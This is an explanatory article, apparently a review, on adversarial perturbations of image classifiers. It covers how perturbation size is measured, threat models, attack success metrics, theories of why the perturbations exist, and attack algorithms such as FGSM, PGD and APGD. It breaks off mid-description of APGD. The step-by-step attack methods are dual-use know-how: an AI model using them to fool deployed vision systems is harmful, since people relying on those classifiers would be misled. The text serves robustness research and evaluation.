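# Adversarial perturbations of image classifiers: attack success and perturbation size across model architectures

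## Adversarial perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image, computed to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and uses GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When a faint pattern that looks like coloured static is added, the photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labels the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern is not a hidden picture of a gibbon.

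Researchers have since found such perturbations for every common design of image classifier. It is harder to establish whether some designs resist them better than others, because the answer depends on how researchers measure the size of a perturbation and what they count as a successful attack.

A network receives an image as a list x of d numbers. A grey image of 28×28 pixels has 784 numbers, one per pixel. A colour image has three per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 224×224 photograph has 150,528. A classifier is a function f that takes x and returns one score for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The confidences above are softmax outputs.

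The loss measures how badly the network does on an image whose correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

For the original panda image, the loss is −log 0.577, or about 0.55. After the attack, the network gives "panda" a probability of at most 0.7%, so the loss is at least 4.96. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the signs of the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps.

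The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. On a correctly classified image, this is the gap between the top two scores. An untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero. An image with a wide margin can still be easy to attack if the margin falls steeply as the pixels change.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial perturbations of deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x, they searched for the perturbation r of minimum length that made a network f assign x + r to a chosen class, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They could solve this problem only approximately, but they found a visually similar, misclassified image for every sample they tried. On handwritten digits, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale where black to white is 1)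 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%, while random noise about fifteen times as large left accuracy at 51%. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends heavily on its direction, so its size is hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it. Many of the perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were computed on. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM and gave a simpler explanation of why the perturbations exist.

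### Norms and units

Write the perturbation as δ, a list of d changes, one for each pixel value. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L0 norm is the number of values that change at all. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ does not double it.)

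For an image of four values and the perturbation (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0), the L∞ norm is 0.2, the L2 norm is about 0.22, the L1 norm is 0.3 and the L0 norm is 2. L0 is not always counted the same way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts changed pixels rather than changed values, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds one to the total instead of three.

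An attack's perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed in a stated norm. An L∞ budget lets every pixel change, but only by a small amount. An L1 budget limits the total change and lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels, though this concentration may matter less than one would expect. When *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped individual changes at 4/255 in an L1 attack on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the success rate fell only from 89.43% to 85.51%.

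Perturbation sizes are often written as fractions like 4/255 because computers store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one stored level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels, roughly 3% of the range. Carlini and Wagner made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify images with changes of at most one level, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

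Not everyone uses this scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, count in whole pixel levels, so their ε of 16 is 16/255. The panda's ε of 0.007 corresponds to one stored level after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers, so it is not equivalent to 1.8/255. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture. Saving the attacked panda as an ordinary 8-bit image file would therefore have erased the attack.

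If each of the d values changes by exactly ε, the sum of squares is dε², so the L2 length is ε√d, and the L1 length is εd. The table applies this conversion to three customary L∞ budgets, for images the size of those in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet.

| Image | Values (d) | L∞ budget | L2 length if every value moves by ε | L1 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
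| 28×28 grey (MNIST) | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 |
| 32×32 colour (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| 224×224 colour (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |

These are upper limits, because a pixel that is already black or white cannot move further in that direction.

The ImageNet budget allows half as much change per value as the CIFAR-10 budget but permits an L2 length three and a half times as great, so the L∞ and L2 columns rank the two budgets in opposite orders. Dividing the L2 length by √d, as Szegedy et al. did when reporting their distortions, removes the effect of image size, but the datasets are still not comparable. MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow et al. note that people can easily read the digits after a change of 0.25 to every pixel. On a photograph the same change would be 64 levels. The classes also differ, since telling a 3 from a 7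 is a different task from telling one dog breed from another.

Even within a single dataset, the same budget can allow perturbations of different sizes. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. They apply the ImageNet budget to networks with different input resolutions, and concede that the attacker's search space is then not fully comparable. A budget of 4/255 allows an L2 length of 10.4 on a 384×384 input, compared with 6.1 on a 224×224 input. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable either. An L2 length of 0.5 changes each value by only 2.3/255 if spread evenly, but the attacker can also use it all to change a single value by half the range.

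### What a norm leaves out

Researchers limit the size of a perturbation so that the correct label stays the same, and usually also in the hope that people will not notice the change. Pixel norms are a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation of a photograph is nearly invisible but changes many pixel values. Conversely, a change with a small norm can remove an edge that people rely on. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested the whole family of pixel norms in a behavioural study and found none that fits human perception. It also surveyed 27 well-cited papers that used such norms and found that half did so because earlier papers had.

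Kurakin and his co-authors kept ε at or below 16 levels because, they argued, people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. User studies suggest that this is optimistic when viewers can compare the image with the original. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared face photographs with perturbed copies side by side. They did no better than chance at 4/255, but picked out the perturbed copy 60.8% of the time at 8/255. Visibility also depends on the attack method. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on vision-language models at the same budget of 16 levels. Participants flagged 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All the images were perturbed and each participant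 had to flag exactly half, so these figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates.

LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of a trained network, may match human perception more closely. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how perceptible people found adversarial images, although the 2019 behavioural study had also warned against distances based on network representations. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a perturbation of 8/255 had an LPIPS distance of 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing.

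Pixel norms remain the standard because they are exact and easy to compute with. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend them more narrowly, arguing that a network that fails to resist norm-bounded attacks is almost certainly unsafe in realistic conditions, though resisting them does not prove it safe.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A size limit is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers have neither, but some can query the network and see its probabilities, while others cannot query it at all. Those without query access can still attempt a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on one network (the surrogate) and applies it to another (the target). Carlini and his co-authors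 recommend white-box tests, following an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, so it needs a perturbation at least as large as the best untargeted attack on the same image. The difference depends on the target, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest wrong class, the hardest, and one picked at random. Kurakin et al. note that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may succeed by only making the classifier confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

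### Scoring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 images right and an attack turns 600 of those into errors. The attack success rate is 75% and robust accuracy is 20%. When both figures come from the same images, the following holds:

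robust accuracy = accuracy without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

One ResNet-18 in RobustBench, trained to withstand attacks, classifies 52.92% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 25.31% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, when each pixel value can change by up to 4/255 of its range. The attacks therefore succeed on about 52% of the images the model originally classified correctly.

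Not all published success rates use this definition. *ROOM* (2022) defines the rate as one minus accuracy, which also counts images the network misclassified before the attack, and gives 80% in the made-up example. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, define a "fooling rate" as the share of images whose predicted label changes. In the example, that could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the 200 images that were already misclassified change label. The less accurate the network, the more these figures differ, which matters when comparing designs with different ordinary accuracy.

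The minimum perturbation of an image is the smallest change, in a stated norm, that alters its predicted class. If one sets it to zero for images the network already misclassifies, robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose minimum perturbation exceeds ε. Researchers can therefore compare architectures by how often attacks succeed at a fixed size, or by the size attacks need to succeed, often summarised as the median minimum perturbation. Both measures can be read from the curve of robust accuracy against ε, the first at a fixed budget and the second at a fixed accuracy.

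A single point on that curve can mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) shows pairs of defended networks whose curves cross, so one performs better at the standard budget and the other at larger budgets. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, white-box attack success stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% on convolutional networks and between 99.5% and 100% on transformers as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. Even the smallest budget was probably larger than necessary to change the classification of most images. If so, these rates are very weak evidence of the perturbation size required.

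Computing the exact robust accuracy or minimum perturbation size is infeasible for networks of practical size. An attack can miss an adversarial perturbation that exists, or find one larger than the minimum. The measured values of both quantities are therefore upper bounds on the true values, and a weak attack inflates them.

### The networks under comparison

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so its early layers respond only to small neighbourhoods of pixels. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them to process each one, using weights that depend on the patches' content. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a typical fixed-size test of two networks of each kind, all trained on attacked images. It used the same attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures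 for each network, with the perturbation size set at 4/255.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a summary of the earlier steps, from each step to the next. The LSTM and the GRU are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps. A state space model also carries a state along a sequence but updates it by a linear rule, which reduces the computation needed for long sequences. S4 and Mamba are the best-known examples. Both kinds of model need the image as a sequence, so someone has to choose the order of its pixels or patches.

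## Why a small change to every pixel can change the predicted class

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score for an image x by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the products and a constant b. The score is w·x + b, where w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all d pixel values. The classifier predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative.

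A perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score fastest by moving every value the full distance ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each product then contributes ε|wᵢ|, whatever the sign of the weight, and nothing cancels:

largest change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

For an MNIST-sized image with 784 values, weights of magnitude 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights moves the score by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.57. If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, the 784 contributions of ±0.002 mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √784 = 0.056. Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.1, but the aligned one moves the score √784 = 28 times as far as a typical random one.

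Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on this sum. The perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε regardless of the number of pixels, but each extra pixel adds to its effect. They tested this explanation on logistic regression, a linear classifier for which FGSM gives exactly the most damaging L∞ perturbation. Their classifier mislabeled 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s without the perturbation and 99% at ε = 0.25.

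Goodfellow et al. argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for small changes to every pixel to change the predicted class. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because networks built from them are easier to train. The paper's examples include the LSTM and the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In Goodfellow et al.'s tests, one FGSM step at ε = 0.25 made a deeper MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

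### The margin divided by the gradient

The same reasoning gives an estimate of the minimum perturbation for any network with usable gradients. If g(x) is the margin and δ is a small perturbation, then g(x + δ) is roughly g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ, where ∇g, the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, replaces the weights.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved the matching statement for the loss: to first order, an attack of size ε raises it by ε times the dual norm of its gradient. The dual norm measures how much a perturbation of size 1 can achieve. For L∞ attacks it is the L1 norm of the gradient, as in the linear example, and for L2 attacks it is the L2 norm. Applied to the margin, their argument gives a largest possible fall of ε times the dual norm of ∇g. The prediction changes when that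 fall uses up the whole margin, so:

- minimum L∞ perturbation ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁, reached by moving each value against the sign of the gradient
- minimum L2 perturbation ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂, reached by moving straight down the gradient

With more than two classes, one computes the ratio for each wrong class and takes the smallest, because the class with the second-highest score does not always require the smallest perturbation. The estimate is good as long as the gradient changes little along the perturbation.

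Suppose the margin is 1.57 and the gradient has 784 entries of magnitude 0.02. The gradient's L1 norm is 15.7 and its L2 norm is 0.56, so the minimum perturbations are 0.1 in L∞ and 2.8 in L2. If a second network has the same margin and the same L1 norm concentrated in 49 entries of magnitude 0.32, its L∞ minimum is still 0.1, but its gradient's L2 norm is 2.24 and its L2 minimum is only 0.7. Two networks with the same L∞ minimum can therefore have L2 minimums that differ by a factor of four.

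It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Simon-Gabriel et al. trained one convolutional design on CIFAR-10 in several ways and found the L1 and L2 gradient norms almost exactly proportional, so protection in one norm carried over to the other. Their attacks were very small, at 0.5% of the pixel range. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that protection did not carry over at the much larger perturbations customary on MNIST. The best defended network of the time, trained on L∞ attacks, was fooled by L2 and L0 perturbations as small as those that fool undefended networks.

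Architecture and training both affect this ratio. The architecture determines how the gradient is composed. By the chain rule, it is a product of the derivatives of successive layers, or of successive time steps in a recurrent network. Training sets the weights, which determine the size of each factor and the margin. A large gradient alone does not show that a network is vulnerable, because doubling the weights and constants of the final layer doubles both the gradient and the margin, leaving the minimum perturbation unchanged. For a given architecture, the ratio can also change as training continues. Simon-Gabriel et al. observed that when they kept training after the training loss had bottomed out, test accuracy could still improve slightly while robustness got much worse. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, so measuring gradients on the training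 set would overestimate a network's robustness.

### Why random noise usually fails

The same arithmetic explains the noise experiment by Szegedy et al., in which half the digits were still classified correctly under noise far larger than a successful attack. A random perturbation of L2 length r changes the margin by an amount with standard deviation r‖∇g‖₂/√d, whereas an adversarial perturbation of the same length changes it by r‖∇g‖₂. Noise k times as long as the minimum adversarial perturbation therefore typically changes the margin by a fraction k/√d of its original size. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so noise ten times as long as the minimum typically changes the margin by 18%. To change the prediction, the noise would have to reduce the margin by at least 5.5 standard deviations, which happens in fewer than one draw in 50 million.

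*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about this effect in a simple model of data. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres are 2c apart, and the classifier is the flat boundary halfway between them. When c is small, the balls overlap almost completely, and the classifier would do badly in two or three dimensions. It does very well in high dimensions because nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about c away from it. A push slightly longer than c, straight towards the boundary, is then enough to change the predicted class. For the same geometric reason, a push in a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary and barely brings the point closer to it.

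For data spread evenly through the balls, the probability that a random push of length up to δ leads to a misclassification is at most

(1 − (c/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

With c = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10, an attack of length 0.2 exists for all but about one point in ten million, while random noise five times as long succeeds at most 2.1% of the time. The theorem allows for unevenly spread data, but the bound is then multiplied by Aⁿ, where A is 1 for evenly spread data and larger otherwise. In this example, A = 1.002 is enough to push the bound above 1, which makes it useless. Real images are far from evenly spread, so the theorem illustrates a mechanism but does not predict results for photographs. It also concerns noise of fixed L2 length. If the noise instead has a fixed size per pixel, its L2 length grows with √n, and its success rate need not shrink as n grows.

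Sutton et al. also ran an experiment on real images that does not depend on these assumptions. They trained 45 small convolutional networks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and found the shortest step along the loss gradient that changed each image's predicted class. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that L2 length and counted an image as vulnerable if at least one changed its class. At equal length, at most 0.26% of the attackable test images were vulnerable in any network. The highest share in any network rose to 1.47% at twice the length and 16.57% at five times. At ten times, the share ranged from 4.7% to 58.8% across the networks, though few of the perturbations worked on individual images, with 83 of 2,000 succeeding for one cat and 4 of 2,000 for one aeroplane.

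Those last figures are far higher than the linear estimate of one in 50 million. The boundary may curve towards the image, but the attack may also have overestimated the minimum perturbation. If its single step along the gradient was about 65% larger than the true minimum, the linear estimate would itself predict at least one hit in 2,000 draws for roughly half the images.

Random noise is a weak attack, and training on it is also a weak defence. Sutton et al. found that adding random noise during training did little to improve resistance to attack, and that large noise reduced accuracy considerably. Goodfellow et al. had earlier found much the same on MNIST, where training with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel lowered the error rate under FGSM only from 89.4% to 86.2%.

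### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

In the linear example, the effect of the attack grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, if the weights keep their size. In real networks, designers start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit, so that the unit's output stays on the same scale. Adding up d terms of size 1/√d gives √d, so Simon-Gabriel et al. corrected the growth rate from d to √d. Going from a 28×28 grey image to a 224×224 colour one therefore multiplies the effect of a fixed change per pixel by about 14 instead of 192.

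The main theorem of Simon-Gabriel et al. extends this from one unit to whole networks. It assumes that ReLU units switch off half of their inputs regardless of the weights, and that every pixel reaches the output through the same pattern of connections. It also assumes random initial weights of the usual scale that are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit. Under these assumptions, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √d, whatever the number and arrangement of the layers. The L2 norm does not grow, so L2 attacks become more effective on larger images only because Simon-Gabriel et al. increase the L2 budget with √d to keep the change per pixel constant.

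They describe the result as almost independent of architecture, but that holds only for the networks they studied, which are fully connected and convolutional networks before training. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, dampens the gradients. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in modern convolutional networks and transformers. It also excludes recurrent networks and state space models, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which violates the assumption that layers are independent. The theorem therefore gives no basis for predicting whether recurrent networks, state space models and transformers are equally vulnerable.

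Simon-Gabriel et al. tested whether the L1 gradient norm still grows with image size after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Ordinary accuracy did not change with size, but the gradient norm still grew with √d, where d is the input dimension, and the networks became easier to attack. Training on PGD attacks weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it.

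Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found no such growth in a linear classifier. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 and trained a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, both are 0.16 per pixel. They argue that enlarging the image raises the original score as much as the attack's effect on it. In terms of the ratio above, the margin grows along with the gradient.

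The two findings are compatible if the extra vulnerability of the convolutional networks comes from weights that training never corrected. When an image is enlarged by copying pixels, the copied neighbours are identical, so nothing in the training data corrects random initial weights that respond to differences between them. An attacker can still use those weights. A support vector machine with a penalty on large weights is unlikely to develop them. This explanation also fits the finding that training on attacks removes the trend, though neither experiment tested it directly.

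### Pockets, near-linearity and tilted boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial perturbations, had instead suggested that misclassified points form tiny pockets in the space of images. The pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never includes a point from one, yet so numerous that one lies close to every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but come arbitrarily close to every point on it. They attributed the pockets to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

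Isolated pockets of adversarial examples would explain why random noise rarely causes errors, but not why perturbations transfer between networks. Szegedy et al. found that perturbations computed on one small MNIST network caused a 6.6% error rate on a larger one, which made no errors under somewhat stronger random noise. Goodfellow et al. objected that separately trained networks have no reason to share the same pockets. They also found that as they increased ε along the FGSM direction, wrong predictions continued over long, unbroken ranges and class scores changed almost linearly, which leaves little support for the pocket explanation.

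Near-linearity explains why small changes to many pixels add up, but not why the margin is small enough for their sum to cross it. Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear classification problem without adversarial perturbations. Its 100×100 images have random noise on the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and an attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey, which anyone can see. The gradient is large but so is the margin, and by the margin formula the minimum L∞ perturbation is half the pixel range.

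The linear explanation depends on whether the first-order estimate predicts the damage from a perturbation. Simon-Gabriel et al. found that it does for small perturbations. Across their CIFAR-10 networks, the average gradient norm almost determined how vulnerable a network was, however they had trained it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the explanation is false. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and the paper takes the explanation to require that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same linear piece. It found them on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. These crossings alone don't falsify the explanation, since a path can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ.

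Tanay and Griffin propose that a tilted decision boundary explains the narrow margin. Images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction with little variation without misclassifying any images, and the tilt brings it close to all of them. Suppose two classes are centred at +1 and −1 on one axis, and both vary on a second axis with a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first axis has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the class centres. Adding 20 times the second coordinate to the first typically shifts the score by only 0.2, so the classifier remains practically as accurate, but its boundary now passes within 0.05 of the centres. An attacker then needs a perturbation only about a twentieth as long.

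In experiments with support vector machines, a strong penalty on large weights removed most of the decision boundary's tilt, while a weak one allowed it. Szegedy et al.'s results on linear MNIST classifiers are consistent with this. Increasing the penalty raised the average distortion needed to change the predicted class from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

The mathematical analysis of tilting covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin call their picture of the general case a severe oversimplification. The evidence for deep networks is indirect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that adversarial images computed on adversarially trained networks lie closer to the region that natural images occupy, and conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

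### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the directions an attacker exploits are useful for classification, whereas the tilting account treats them as nearly useless. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value correlates with the label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A useful feature that loses this correlation under attack is non-robust. Standard training favours any useful feature, so a network learns both robust and non-robust ones, and an attacker changes the prediction by altering the non-robust ones.

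Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. Take each training image, say a dog, choose a target class, say cat, and compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer "cat".
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone, and test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

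To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong or arbitrary. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful from these labels. The table gives the second network's accuracy on ordinary test images for CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
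| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the last row, all the training images of dogs might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned the visible shape of a dog would label every real dog in the test "cat" and score badly. To reach 43.7%, the network must have relied on what the perturbations added.

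Ilyas et al. report two objections from other researchers. Gabriel Goh estimated that some visible features of the target class leak into the perturbed images in the random-target version and account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection does not apply to the fixed-target version, where visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify, which shows that some perturbations are quirks of one network. Ilyas et al. accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of adversarial perturbations, even without such quirks.

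The enlarged CIFAR-10 images are harder for Ilyas et al. to explain. Copying pixels adds no new features to the data, yet it made the networks easier to attack, so some of the vulnerability must come from the network and its initial weights. But Ilyas et al. also have strong evidence that the same architecture can be fragile or fairly resistant depending on its training data. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the training images so that mainly the features it relied on remained informative. Standard training on the rebuilt images then produced networks with substantial robust accuracy on ordinary test images, even when the new network had a different architecture.

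Architecture may still affect which of the available features a network learns. Ilyas et al. trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. Five networks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that a transfer attack's success depends partly on how similar the target's features are to the surrogate's. A low success rate may mean only that the two networks learned different features, and the target could be just as easy to fool with a perturbation computed on its own gradients.

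## How attacks compute a perturbation

An attack on a single image tries to solve one of two problems. A fixed-budget attack takes the image x, its correct label y and a budget ε, and looks for the perturbation within that budget that raises the loss the most:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

It returns a perturbed image, and the attack succeeds if the network misclassifies it. A minimum-norm attack takes the image and label without a budget, and looks for the minimum perturbation:

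minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the network misclassifying x + δ

The attack returns a perturbation, and the size of that perturbation is the result. In both problems, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The solution for a linear classifier can be worked out by hand, but there is no formula for deep networks, so attacks approach the solution step by step.

### The norm decides which pixels change

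Suppose a linear classifier with weights 3 and 1 gives an image with two pixel values a score of 0.8, and the class changes when the score drops to zero. Lowering the first value by a and the second by b lowers the score by 3a + b, so the attacker needs 3a + b = 0.8. As shown earlier, the minimum perturbation is the margin, here 0.8, divided by the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is 4 for L∞ attacks, √10 for L2 attacks, and 3, the largest single weight, for L1 attacks.

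| Norm the attacker minimises | Change to first value | Change to second value | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.283 | 0.4 |
| L2 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.253 | 0.32 |
| L1 | −0.267 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

Suppose an attack can change two values, and changing the first has three times the effect of changing the second. Under L∞, the second value can move as far as the first without adding to the perturbation's size, so the attacker moves both by the full amount. Under L2, the attacker moves each value in proportion to its effect. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the size whichever value it is applied to, so the attacker changes only the first. On a photograph, L∞ attacks therefore change nearly every pixel, while L1 attacks change few.

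If an attack minimises one norm, measuring its perturbation in another norm overstates the minimum in that other norm. The L∞ solution has an L1 size of 0.4, which is 50% more than the L1 minimum. The valid pixel range also affects the minimum perturbation. If the first pixel value were only 0.1, it could fall by at most 0.1, and the second would have to fall by 0.5 to make up the rest.

### FGSM and PGD

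FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

It then stops, whether or not the class has changed. In the example, a budget of 0.1 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, and the attack fails. A budget of 0.3 lowers it to −0.4, so the attack succeeds but uses more than the 0.2 it needed. A targeted attack instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target class's loss. On a deep network, the gradient changes along the step, so a direction that works well near the original image may work badly further out.

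Kurakin et al. therefore split the step into several smaller ones and recomputed the gradient before each. PGD develops this idea. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, set the two methods side by side. Iterative FGSM starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T, so it cannot leave the budget. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and can use any step size α, so it needs a projection P after each step:

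xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

The projection replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For L∞, it clips each value separately. If a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and a step takes it to 0.55, the projection moves it back to 0.53. For L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. For L1, it shrinks every change by the same amount and sets changes smaller than that amount to zero, which keeps the perturbation concentrated in few values. In each case, the result must also stay within the valid pixel range.

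PGD uses the sign function only for L∞ budgets, where a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. For L2 budgets, it follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Tao et al. note that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems, so PGD offers no guarantee of finding the highest loss within the budget.

PGD stops after a set number of steps. Researchers often restart it from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run changes the predicted class. Restarts help because the loss can have several peaks within the perturbation budget. For L1 attacks on ResNet-50, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports that using five runs instead of one, and keeping the result with the highest loss, raised the success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%.

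### APGD and the choice of loss

PGD's step size is hard to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so the number of iterations says little about how strong an attack is. Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step as it goes, and the user sets only the number of iterations:

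1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range open to each pixel.
2. At each iteration, take a projected gradient step, then combine 75% of that move with 25% of the previous move and project again.
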